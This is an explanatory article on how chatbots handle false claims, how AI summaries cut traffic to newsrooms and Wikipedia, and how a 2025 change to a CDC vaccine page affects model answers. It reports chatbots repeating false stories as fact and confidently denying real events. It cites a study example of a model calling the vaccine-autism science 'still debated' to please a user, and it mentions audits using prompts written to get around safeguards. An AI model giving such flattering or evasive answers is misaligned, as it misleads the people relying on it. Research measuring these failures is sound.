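Eleven months before the NPR test, NewsGuard had reported a failure rate of 35 percent. In NPR's test, roughly one-quarter of answers didn't count as debunks, but the two tests are too different to show that chatbots had improved. NewsGuard's August 2025 audit covered ten tools, including some that few people use, and its false claims concerned health, companies and domestic politics as well as international affairs. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, the audit also used malicious prompts, written to get around a model's safeguards,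 which the NPR test left out. However, NPR counted muddled answers as failures, which may have made its test stricter.

Topic alone can change such figures substantially. ISD, a research institute that studies extremism and disinformation, found that chatbots cited twice as many sources attributed to the Russian state when asked about peace talks as when asked about Ukrainian refugees.

*AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (NewsGuard, 2025) reports that the share of chatbot responses containing false information rose from 18 percent in August 2024 to 35 percent in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero. NewsGuard classes every response as false, a refusal or a debunk, so the share of debunks must have risen too, from 51 to 65 percent. Among the questions that chatbots did answer, the false share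 rose from about 26 to 35 percent, a smaller increase than the headline suggests.

Whether this made the chatbots less truthful depends on how bad a refusal is compared with a false answer. For someone checking a rumour about a medicine, a false answer is surely worse than none. NewsGuard blames the change on web search, which led chatbots to use whatever they found to answer questions they had previously refused.

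### Asking again after a fact check appears

If missing coverage causes the errors, supplying it should correct them. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began testing this in February 2026. Just before publishing an article about a false claim, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about the claim. They asked again after the article came out.

In the first five months they found 39 major errors. For example, most of the models asked described an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair flight as real. All of those models got it right after Full Fact's article appeared. Grok also stopped describing a fake image of Jewish charity ambulances on fire as real, and one Gemini model stopped stating that the British commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. Both cited Full Fact's articles in their corrected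 answers.

Other errors survived fact checks. Two Gemini models still described a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real, even though Grok and another Gemini model had corrected their answers using the fact check. Grok also still described a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. When Full Fact first asked whether Britain had banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, Grok correctly said no but attributed to him a remark he hadn't made. After the fact check, it dropped the remark but wrongly said he wasn't the mayor of New York.

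Full Fact didn't report how many answers were correct, so readers can't calculate an error rate from its count. Google said the charity had used outdated models through a developer channel, and that the public version of Gemini consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI made a similar complaint, and added that the prompts had linked to social media posts instead of including the pictures. Chatbots can also answer differently from one day to the next, so fact checks may not have caused every change. But where the new answer cited Full Fact's article, the article very probably caused the change.

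A larger experiment gave models the fact checks directly. Matthew DeVerna, a researcher at Stanford, and his colleagues asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 political claims. The American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already put each claim into one of six categories, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and the models had to predict which. The team scored them by macro F1, which is worked out for each category from precision (the share of the model's uses of a label that were right) and recall (the share of claims with that label that the model found), and then averaged:

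F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models relying on what they had learned in training scored between roughly 0.1 and 0.3. Random guessing among the six categories would score about 0.17 at most. Reasoning at length before answering added only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models somewhat, but Google's often failed to find useful pages. When the researchers gave the models relevant summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

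The researchers conclude that access to the right information matters more than how models reason about it. That is a fair reading, but the test was easy. The models were given summaries drawn from the same articles whose ratings they had to predict, so they were close to looking up the answer. The experiment shows that models can use a fact check once someone has written it, but it didn't test how well they would do with the raw evidence the fact-checkers started from.

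Wack's research covers false stories that no one has fact-checked yet. In a working paper, he found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and other researchers also found that including fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers about such claims. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) examined the pages that several chatbots cited when searching the web about disputed claims, and found that all of them relied strongly on fact-checking sites. Much of the chatbots' truthfulness about rumours therefore depends on a few small organisations, whose verdicts researchers also use to mark the chatbots' answers.

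### A false story in established newspapers

More coverage helps only if reporters have checked the facts. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, social media users claimed that a Chinese cargo plane had turned off its transponder and secretly flown military supplies to Iran. As evidence, they posted a screenshot from Flightradar24, a flight-tracking website, in which a plane from the Luxembourg airline Cargolux appeared over Iran. Britain's *Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au carried the story.

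NewsGuard looked up the flight numbers and found that none of the planes had entered Iranian airspace. Flightradar24 and Cargolux confirmed this. But when NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about the story six days after it first appeared, six repeated it as fact (Talbot and Olson, *AI False Claims Monitor*, 2025). Perplexity's account on X, which answers users' questions automatically, told people that "multiple credible reports" confirmed it.

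Chatbots that searched for the story found plenty of articles, so this wasn't a data void. Some of the articles came from outlets that NewsGuard itself rates highly, such as News.com.au, with a perfect score of 100, and the *Telegraph*, with 75. A chatbot that trusted only reputable outlets could still have got it wrong.

The number of articles also mattered less than it seemed to, because the articles weren't independent checks. They traced back to people who had misread a flight-tracking map.

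Talbot and Olson argue that AI can't do the basic work of a journalist, such as phoning an airline. That was a reasonable description of chatbots in 2025, but it may change. A system that can use websites could look up a flight's history, as NewsGuard did, but it would first need a reason to doubt a story that two well-known news organisations had published.

### When silence is evidence

People often reject a rumour because they think they would have heard if it were true. If a colleague says that Canada has declared war on the United States, someone in New York can safely disbelieve it, since the newspapers would be writing about little else. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg analysed this kind of reasoning in his book *Relying on Others* and in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). He thinks that it can give people knowledge, but only under certain conditions. Bayruns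 García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, sets out five:

1. Some person or organisation tends to report on matters of this kind.
2. That source reliably uncovers and publishes them.
3. Enough time has passed for it to have done so.
4. The hearer has come across no such report.
5. The hearer would have come across a report if there had been one.

How much silence proves depends on how likely a report would have been. Suppose that *c* is the chance that, if the rumour were true, a reliable source would have reported it by now and the hearer would have seen the report. If reliable sources never report the rumour when it's false, then Bayes' theorem gives:

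P(true, given silence) = P(true) × (1 − *c*) / (P(true) × (1 − *c*) + P(false))

Someone who starts out thinking a rumour is as likely to be true as false should, after hearing nothing, lower its probability to about 5 percent if *c* is 95 percent, but only to about 44 percent if *c* is 20 percent. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) argue similarly in *The epistemology of absence-based inference* that absence of evidence is evidence of absence when a source would supply evidence for nearly everything true in some area and for little that is false.

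This reasoning would have helped with some of the data voids above. The death of a Danish pilot in Ukraine would have been major news in Denmark. A chatbot that found the Hansen story only on pro-Russian sites, days after the attack, could have treated the silence of the Danish press as strong evidence against it, without waiting for a fact check. Levy (2026) similarly argues in *Social Epistemic Warrant?* that people can reasonably dismiss an objection to a well-established scientific theory without seeing experts answer it, if experts would have dealt with a good objection and the news would have spread.

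Levy adds that this works only for matters that attract attention. If a video claims that scientists have slightly revised their estimate of how much the planet will warm, viewers can't dismiss it just because they haven't heard the news elsewhere, since the press might not report such a small change. Similarly, a chatbot can't learn much from the absence of newspaper coverage of an obscure claim about a laboratory in Armenia.

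### Towns with few reporters

Goldberg's first two conditions are hardest to meet in local news. In an article for the Illinois Times, he points out that many people still expect as much local coverage as they had before so many outlets disappeared. His example is a local prison. Readers who hear nothing about it may assume that nothing is wrong there, when there may be no reporter who covers it.

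A chatbot is likely to make the same mistake. If somebody asks whether any prisoners have died in a county jail this year, and a search turns up nothing, the chatbot can truthfully say that it found no reports, but it can't infer that there were no deaths. If one anonymous blog alleges that a prisoner died, the lack of national coverage is hardly evidence against the blog, since the national press wouldn't normally cover such a story. Stories often reach larger outlets through smaller ones. Pedersen and Kallestrup note Gelfert's observation that news agencies depend on their reporters in the field and national agencies depend on the global ones. If no local outlet or field reporter covers a story, a newspaper with a good record may never learn about it.

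A town can also have a newspaper that ignores part of what happens there. Bayruns García imagines a white factory worker in Detroit in the 1980s who hears that the police keep stopping Black drivers for no good reason. The worker rejects the claim because he thinks he would have read about it in the *Detroit Free Press*. In the example, the claim is true, but the paper hasn't reported it because of racial injustice. The worker reasons as the New Yorker did about Canada. Levy notes that in such cases a person may be unable to tell from his own thinking that the reasoning has failed.

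### Events after training ends

Language models have a further problem with the fifth condition. A model can't have learned about events that happened after its training data ends, so unless it searches, *c* is zero for those events. Its lack of information about a later event is then no evidence of whether the event happened.

Tests have given conflicting results on whether models judge claims less accurately when the claims postdate their training data. *RealFactBench* (2025) found that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 70 percent on claims from before 2024 to 49 percent on claims from after its training data ended. But in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), the same model scored higher on later claims (80 percent against 73), and the older GPT-3.5 improved by even more. The paper suggests that some of the later claims concerned earlier events, which the models might have read about.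 Another possible reason is that fact-checkers mostly pick claims they suspect are false, so a model that rejects anything surprising will often be right.

The same habit leads to mistakes when something surprising is true. On 3 January 2026 the United States attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, *Wired* asked several chatbots why. ChatGPT replied that the attack hadn't happened. Perplexity, which advertises real-time answers, replied that credible reporting didn't support the premise and that any such claims were probably misinformation. A Perplexity spokesman said that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and so might have given it less computing power.

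News organisations around the world had reported the capture, so all the conditions that concern the press were met. *Wired* attributed the errors to the models' training cutoff, which was September 2024 for that version of ChatGPT. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Two days after the attack, the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the first answer was wrong because ChatGPT hadn't searched. Searching costs money and takes time, so these systems decide for each question whether to search.

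Nothing suggests that ChatGPT was lying, since its training data gave it no reason to think that Maduro had been captured. But it was careless to deny that an event took place because it had no record of it. Claude also first said that it had no information about an invasion and that none had happened as of January 2025, when its knowledge ended. According to WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, Claude then said it would look for more recent news, found ten sources and gave a short, accurate account of that morning's events.

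## AI answers and the income of the newsrooms they draw on

When Claude looked up the capture of Maduro, it relied on reporting that news organisations had paid for. Anyone who read only its summary got the news without visiting those organisations' websites, so they earned no advertising income from that reader. If enough people do the same, later answers may have less reporting to draw on.

In 1980, Grossman and Stiglitz described a similar problem in financial markets in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. In their model, traders can pay to learn something about an asset's return. Those who pay buy when the news is good, which pushes up the price. Other traders see the price rise and learn the news for free. As more traders pay, the price reveals more, and each trader gains less by paying.

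If the price revealed everything informed traders know, nobody would pay for information. The price would then reveal nothing, and information would be worth paying for again, so the market could never settle. It can settle only if something else, such as random changes in supply, also moves the price and partly hides what the informed traders know. They then keep enough of an advantage to cover their costs.

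When a chatbot summarises a newspaper's months-long investigation within minutes, the newspaper is in a similar position to a trader who pays for information that the market price then reveals to everyone. The trader loses because the profit depended on knowing something others didn't. The newspaper makes its money by attracting readers, so it loses only when people read the summary instead of visiting its site.

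### A model of producers, readers and AI

In *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) model a market in which advertisers pay producers of information in proportion to the time people spend on their sites. These producers are newsrooms and anyone else who publishes new information, true or false. Some consumers can spot false stories without effort, and the rest can't tell them from true ones.

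AI companies make no decisions in the model. They affect it through λ, the share of people's time that goes to intermediaries instead of producers, and γ, the efficiency with which information gets processed and passed on. If all stories are true, the model comes down to two equations:

change in Q = I − δQ

I = ((1 − λ) × v / c)^(1 / (ε − σ))

Q is the stock of information in society, I is the flow of new information, and δ is the rate at which old information stops being useful. v is the value of new information to consumers, and c reflects the cost of producing it. The exponent depends on how steeply costs rise with output (ε) and how much more attention people give to news when there is more of it (σ).

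Both v and c depend on Q. Reporting is hard when Q is very low, because reporters have little to build on, and another story adds little when Q is very high.

A rise in λ always reduces the stock. With the values Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet use in their graphs, raising λ from 20 to 40 percent lowers the long-run stock by about a fifth. Once λ passes about 50 percent, the only stable level of the stock is zero, which they call an information collapse. They chose the values for illustration, so the 50 percent threshold isn't a forecast.

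A rise in γ could leave people better or worse informed. It makes reporting cheaper, but it also makes being first with a story less valuable. People end up worse informed if the stock of stories shrinks by a larger factor than their access to it grows. Suppose they can draw on half of 100 stories, which gives them 50. If AI lets them draw on 70 percent but only 60 stories remain, they have 42. If 80 remain, they have 56.

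Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet also point out that AI's mistakes currently protect news producers, because people who don't trust an answer go to the source. If models reproduced reporting more accurately, fewer people might do so, and newsrooms could in time produce less reporting for the models to draw on.

The model can also include false stories. If both groups of consumers value new information equally, its equations imply that producers publish only true stories when two numbers add up to more than 1: the share of consumers who can spot a false story, and the cost of producing a false story as a fraction of the cost of a true one. If 70 percent of consumers can spot false stories and the relative cost is 40 percent, the sum is 1.1. If AI cuts the relative cost to 20 percent, the sum falls to 0.9 and some producers start publishing false stories. Losing visits doesn't change the mix of true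 and false stories, because it reduces the income from both alike.

The model leaves out subscriptions and producers' concern for their reputations, both of which could help a careful newspaper. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet cite a field experiment in which concern about AI-generated misinformation lowered trust in news overall but raised demand for the most trusted sources. They also suggest that a single dominant AI company might hold back to avoid ruining its sources, whereas competing companies might not.

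### When an investigation stops paying for itself

Suppose an investigation costs a newsroom $20,000 and attracts a million page views, each thousand of which brings in $25 of advertising. The newsroom earns $25,000 and makes a profit of $5,000. It breaks even at 800,000 views, so the investigation stops paying for itself once the newsroom has lost more than 20 percent of its readers. In general, the share it can afford to lose is:

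1 − cost / (income per view × number of views)

How many readers the newsroom can lose before the investigation loses money depends heavily on advertising rates. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, use industry figures to estimate that a thousand page views bring in between about $9 and $31. At $31, the newsroom could lose about 35 percent of its readers, but at $9 the investigation would lose money from the start.

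Few newsrooms decide story by story like this. Many fund investigations from subscriptions or the income from more popular pages, and some accept a loss to protect their reputation. But reporting can fall suddenly even when readership falls gradually. In the example, losing 19 percent of readers only reduces the profit, while losing slightly more removes the financial reason to investigate.

### Clicks lost to Google's summaries

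Google puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above the links on many results pages. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, measured the summaries' effect in a randomised experiment. They paid 1,065 people in the United States to keep a Chrome extension installed for two weeks in early 2026. For one group, the extension removed the summaries and moved the links up to fill the gap, and very few people noticed.

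Google produced a summary for about 42 percent of searches. When it did, people who saw the summary clicked on an average of 0.38 links to outside websites, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension had hidden it. That is a reduction of 38 percent, which Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8 percent. On searches without a summary, the groups did not clearly differ. Across all searches, the draft's figures imply roughly 15 percent fewer clicks to outside websites.

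Links inside the summaries accounted for only about 8 percent of clicks, so they did little to make up for this. Hiding the summaries also didn't make people less satisfied with their searches. But the experiment covered websites of every kind and only desktop users, so it doesn't measure how much newspapers lost.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan studied whether Google's AI Overviews reduced search visits to Wikipedia. AI Overviews became a standard part of American search in May 2024 but only started to become standard in the European Union in early 2025. They therefore compared search visits to English articles with visits to the same articles in German and French, using about half a million articles for each comparison. By the end of 2024, visits to the English articles had fallen by 5.45 percent relative to the German ones and 4.82 percent relative to the French. They estimated the loss at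 about 100 million visits a month.

Only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on people who saw summaries was probably larger. The estimate also varies with the comparison group. It was 16.5 percent with Japanese articles, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat that figure only as support for the direction of the effect. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) still cites an older figure of about 15 percent for English Wikipedia.

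Intermediaries don't always take readers away. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier research that found news sites in Spain lost traffic when Google News became unavailable there. They also cite a study that found more comments on Reddit after the introduction of AI Overviews, which often link to it.

### Wikipedia's readers and editors

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, counts page views directly and tries to separate people from bots. Open Future's *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (2026) reports that human page views fell by 8 percent in 2025 and by an average of 11.7 percent in the first five months of 2026. Human page views totaled 12.4 billion in May 2026, the fewest in any month since this count began in 2015.

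AI may not be the main cause of the decline in traffic. Henner (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, notes that page views on Wikimedia's sites fell by 9 percent between 2016 and 2025, while the number of internet users grew by 83 percent. Henner, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, mainly blames younger people's preference for scrolling over searching and reading, and says AI has sped up the decline.

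The pattern across topics suggests that AI plays a somewhat larger role. In *Wikipedia's traffic drop*, Villa (2026) examined 5,000 articles in eight languages and found that views of articles on mathematics, physical sciences and technology had fallen by 43 to 85 percent, while biographies and geography had lost less than 10 percent in half the languages. A general move from reading to video would probably have affected biographies as well. The difference makes more sense if people now take homework and technical questions to chatbots, though Villa's figures can't confirm that.

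Wikipedia carries no advertising, but it still needs visitors because they see its appeals for donations and some become editors after noticing a mistake. Henner reports that new registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025. Yet edits rose by 37 percent, and he thinks the encyclopedia has never been better. So far, the loss of readers hasn't visibly damaged the articles that AI models learn from, but fewer people now maintain them.

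### Why news traffic is harder to interpret

Tobitt (2026), in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*, reports that visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33 percent between November 2024 and November 2025, according to Chartbeat, a company that measures publishers' web traffic. If half of the example newsroom's readers came from Google, it would lose about 17 percent of its readers, slightly less than the loss that would make its investigations unprofitable. Media leaders surveyed in 51 countries expected search visits to fall by another 43 percent over three years, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. That further fall would make the newsroom's investigations unprofitable.

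But the size of the fall depends on the starting date. Chartbeat's figure for November 2025 was only 21 percent below May 2023, so visits must have risen by about 18 percent before they fell. The United States held a presidential election in November 2024, and people read more news than usual that month. That may be partly why the fall was larger there, at 38 percent according to Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media*.

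Nic Newman, who wrote the Reuters Institute report that published Chartbeat's figures, said it wasn't clear how much of the fall was due to AI Overviews. Briefly's *AI Is Still Hammering News Sites, Google Search and Social Referrals Plunge* quotes him as saying that Google had largely kept the summaries away from hard news. Press Gazette reports that only 4 percent of people in Britain and 6 percent in the United States used chatbots for news in 2026. In a survey that PPC Land describes, 4 percent of chatbot users said they often or always clicked through to the source, compared with 19 percent for search results.

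Chartbeat's totals can't separate the effect of AI from changes in how Google ranks pages, people's move to social media and video, or how much news there was. They also count visits instead of income. None of these studies measures how lost clicks affected newsrooms' budgets, closures or the number of stories that went unpublished.

Counting closures wouldn't show whether AI answers are reducing newsrooms' income, because American local newspapers were closing long before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet describe how search engines and social media had already drawn away the audiences that advertisers paid to reach. Full Fact's *A system under strain* (2026) describes growing political, legal and economic pressure on fact-checkers, but a fact-checking charity funded mainly by grants loses little income when a reader doesn't click.

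### Cheaper reporting and licence fees

AI could also sustain reporting by making it cheaper. If the newsroom in the example lost 30 percent of its readers, its advertising income would fall to $17,500, but it could carry on if AI tools cut the cost of an investigation by $2,500. Full Fact's experience suggests that such savings might come from using AI to find claims to check. During Britain's 2024 election campaign, its tools searched 136 million words of articles, transcripts and social media posts for such claims. The charity published about 217 verdicts, and more than 40 organisations have used the same tools.

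A licence fee of $2,500 from an AI company would have the same effect. Wikimedia already charges companies such as Google and Meta, according to The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026). Its articles remain free, but Henner explains that the companies pay for fast, reliable access to them.

Agarwal and Sen doubt that fees can fully replace visits, because a visitor may come back or subscribe. They also worry that publishers would come to depend on Google for money. Google plans to let publishers keep their work out of its AI summaries, starting with a test in Britain, but Stronach, in *Study*, quotes a competition lawyer who complains that this gives them no way to earn money from it. A publisher that opts out may still lose visits to a summary based on other sites. If many good publishers opted out, the summaries might get worse.

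Licensing also solves only part of the original problem, because anyone who reads an investigation can pass on what it found. Licensing is likely to help large publishers most, since they can bargain. A local paper whose story about the county jail gets 20,000 views would earn $500 from advertising at the example's rate, and it has little to offer Google in a negotiation.

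## The US vaccine safety page that changed in November 2025

A government health agency doesn't depend on advertising, so it loses no income when a chatbot summarises its pages. But it works for elected politicians and their appointees, who can change what it publishes. On 19 November 2025, they changed a web page about vaccines and autism on the site of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency.

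CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* gives the page's wording before and after the change. The CDC had written that "there is no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder", and that the same was true of vaccine ingredients. In the new text, the CDC says that denying a link isn't based on evidence, because studies "have not ruled out the possibility" of infant vaccines causing autism. It also says that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link.

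The CDC kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" on its page *Autism and Vaccines*, with an asterisk after it. In a footnote, the agency explained that it had kept the heading because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate's health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, is a Republican and a doctor whose support was decisive in confirming Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, as health secretary. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Cassidy said in February that Kennedy had promised not to remove such language from the CDC's website.

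The CDC therefore denied a link between vaccines and autism in the page's heading and rejected that denial in the text. A chatbot quoting the page accurately could report that the CDC rules out a link if it retrieved only the heading, or that the CDC doesn't if it retrieved only the first lines of text.

### Reasons and reactions

The CDC is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which Kennedy runs. HHS spokesman Andrew Nixon called the change "a common-sense update" in line with "gold standard science". He said that studies hadn't definitively ruled out a link, and that public health agencies had ignored or dismissed some research on how vaccines might cause autism. On the page, HHS also argues that the old statement broke the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of what they publish. It adds that federal agencies had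 spread the statement to prevent vaccine hesitancy.

CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines* reports that several CDC officials gave a different account, saying that political appointees at HHS had devised the change and told an employee in the acting director's office to make it. Previously, staff had changed the page only after consulting specialists at two CDC centres, one for birth defects and developmental disabilities and the other for immunisation. Kennedy later told The New York Times that he had ordered the change himself.

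Debra Houry, who had resigned as the CDC's chief medical officer in August, said the agency's scientists had no part in the change. Daniel Jernigan, who resigned the same month, said Kennedy seemed to be moving from evidence-based decisions to "decision-based evidence making".

The American Academy of Pediatrics, the main US pediatricians' group, rejected the new text. Its president, Susan Kressly, said independent researchers in seven countries had conducted about 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering 5.6 million people, and found no link between vaccines and autism. The Autism Science Foundation said it was "appalled". Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group that Kennedy founded, called the change the biggest health reversal of our lifetime.

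HHS revised the page in July 2026, while President Trump's nominee to lead the CDC, Erica Schwartz, needed Cassidy's support. It replaced the footnote's mention of the agreement with a statement that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. Cassidy called this a sign of good faith, but CIDRAP News' *Cassidy clears the way for CDC nominee* describes it as a minor update, since the sentence about studies not ruling out a link remained. Owermohle's *White House nominee for CDC director advances to full Senate vote* quotes Cassidy as saying that the administration was committed to removing more misinformation. The heading, the asterisk and the disputed sentence were all still there on 5 September 2026.

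### Three claims about vaccines and autism

A model that reads this page has to keep three claims apart:

- Vaccines cause autism.
- Studies have not ruled out that vaccines cause autism.
- The CDC states that studies have not ruled it out.

The first claim, that vaccines cause autism, is about a found fact, and the evidence is strongly against it. A model can't truthfully assert it or attribute it to the CDC, which stops short of making it.

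The third is true, as anyone can confirm by opening the page. A model should give it with a date, because it will stop being true if the CDC changes the text. But it's a poor answer to a parent who asks whether vaccines cause autism, because the parent will probably take the agency's statement as a reason to worry. If the model believes there is no link and offers only the CDC's statement, it misleads the parent without saying anything false, which isn't honest.

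The second claim is harder to judge because it has two meanings. It is true in the strict sense that no study has shown the chance of any effect to be exactly zero. But most readers will take it to mean that scientists still regard the question as open, which is false.

The page mixes the two meanings. For the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, the CDC acknowledges that official reviews found strong evidence that it is not associated with autism. For the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, it quotes a 2012 review by the Institute of Medicine, which found the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a causal relationship. Reviews in 2014 and 2021 left that finding unchanged.

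A truthful answer can include the facts that large studies have found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, that researchers have tested some other infant vaccines less directly, and that there is no good evidence that any of these vaccines causes autism. A shortage of direct studies on a vaccine limits how precisely anyone can describe its effects, but it isn't evidence that the vaccine does harm.

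Vague wording would leave all this out. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which studies models' tendency to agree with users, gives an example in which a user asks how vaccines cause autism. One response calls the science "complex and still debated" and never mentions the consensus against a link. The paper classifies this as a factual failure. A model would fail in the same way if it adopted the CDC's new position in its everyday sense.

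### Why no study can rule out a link

Alison Singer, the president of the Autism Science Foundation, said after the change that no study can show that one thing doesn't cause another, and also that science had answered the question about vaccines. The two statements are compatible because a study can show that any effect must be very small without showing that it is zero.

Suppose researchers compare 500,000 vaccinated children with 500,000 unvaccinated ones, and find that exactly 2 percent of each group is autistic. The usual 95 percent margin of error on the difference between two equal groups is:

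margin = 1.96 × √(2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the share of autistic children and *n* the number in each group. The margin is about 0.055 percentage points, so even this result, with identical rates in both groups, is compatible with about five extra cases in every 10,000 vaccinated children. Studying four times as many children would halve the margin, but no finite number would reduce it to zero. A larger sample also wouldn't remove any unmeasured differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated families.

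Someone determined to keep the question open can also ask for studies of a smaller group. The CDC objects that the MMR studies fail to account for "potential vulnerable subgroups". Researchers could study children with a genetic condition and find no link, and a critic could then ask about those who also had a fever on the day of vaccination. Sam Brandsen, an autistic researcher at the University of Alberta, told CIDRAP News that it wasn't clear what further proof would satisfy Kennedy or the CDC.

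By this standard, studies also haven't ruled out that common foods such as carrots cause autism. A useful standard would require evidence that excludes any effect large enough to matter compared with the diseases that vaccines prevent. Research could meet that standard, and for the MMR vaccine it largely has.

### How far a source's statement should move belief

Probability theory can put a number on how much a source's word is worth. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a claim is true after a source has made a statement supporting it is:

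P(true, given statement) = P(true) × P(statement if true) / P(statement)

The probability that the claim is false has the same form:

P(false, given statement) = P(false) × P(statement if false) / P(statement)

Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(statement), which is hard to estimate. What remains uses odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it's false:

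posterior odds = prior odds × P(statement if true) / P(statement if false)

The prior odds are the odds before hearing the statement, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more likely the source would be to make the statement if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a model gives the claim that vaccines cause autism a probability of 0.1 percent, or odds of 1 to 999. A careful agency then announces that studies haven't ruled out a link. The probability that it would announce this is 0.9 if there is a link and 0.01 if there isn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 90, which raises the odds to 90 to 999 and the probability to about 8 percent. An increase that large would justify a serious look at the evidence, though the claim would still probably be false.

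Now suppose that the words on the page are the same, but the agency's leaders want the announcement made whatever the evidence shows. The probability of the announcement is then 0.9 whether or not there is a link. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability of a link stays at 0.1 percent.

A model can rarely determine which kind of agency it is dealing with, but an estimate is enough. If it assigns a 10 percent chance that the agency would make the statement whether or not it was true, then P(statement if false) is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.099.

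| Chance that the agency would make the statement regardless | P(statement if false) | Probability of a link afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 8.3% |
| 10% | 0.099 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 0.455 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 0.9 | 0.1% |

A modest suspicion of political pressure removes most of the statement's value as evidence. A careful agency would rarely raise a false alarm, so if there is no link, political pressure quickly becomes a likelier explanation for the announcement than an honest mistake.

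Kennedy's supporters could make the same argument about the old statement. If federal agencies denied a link to prevent vaccine hesitancy, as the page now alleges, they would have denied it whether or not it existed, so their denial would not be evidence either. Under the formula, a model has to take this seriously, and a model that believed there was no link only because the CDC said so would have to reconsider.

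But the evidence against a link never came only from the CDC. Researchers in seven countries did the studies that Kressly cites, and most of them had no reason to protect an American agency's message. A model that gave no weight to the CDC's old or new statements would still have those studies to draw on.

The heading with the asterisk deserves no weight either. The CDC said it kept those words because of a political agreement, so they would have been there whatever the evidence showed. A chatbot that cites the heading as proof that vaccines are safe is right about their safety, but the heading doesn't support that conclusion.

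A statement that goes against what a source wants is much stronger evidence. If Kennedy's department announced that its own research had found no link, the likelihood ratio would strongly favour there being none, since officials who hoped to find one would be very unlikely to invent that result. The department has made no such announcement. *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that the research had produced no evidence of a link by August 2026. A department so keen to find a link would probably have published such evidence quickly, so the fact that it hasn't is slight evidence against one, though the research isn't finished.

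### Pages that copy the agency

Angela Rasmussen, a virologist who co-edits the journal *Vaccine*, told KFF Health News that people would cite the revised page as evidence. If they do, a chatbot searching the web may find the CDC's new sentence on dozens of sites and treat it as a widely held view.

When sources make their mistakes independently, a model can multiply their likelihood ratios. But once the CDC has published the sentence, a site that automatically repeats the CDC will carry it whether or not vaccines cause autism, so the site's own likelihood ratio is 1.

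Treating copies as independent sources can make very weak evidence look strong. Suppose the CDC's statement has a likelihood ratio of only 2, which raises the probability of a link from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. If ten sites carry the statement and a model counts each as a separate source, it will double the odds ten times, multiplying them by 1,024 and raising the probability to about 51 percent. If all ten sites copied the CDC, the probability should still be 0.2 percent.

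A model can look for signs of copying, such as sites that share a distinctive phrase, cite the same page or adopt a new position just after the CDC did. A search system could also match short sequences of words, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese party scripts. Paraphrases are harder to detect, but if a site gives no other basis for a claim, it probably doesn't have one.

Repeating a claim adds some evidence for it if the person repeating it, such as a doctor who has read the studies, would have rejected it had it been false. Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, reports that many paediatricians feel they can no longer send families to the CDC, and that some are writing their own guidance. If they examine the research themselves, their agreement will be better evidence than it was when they all pointed to one website.

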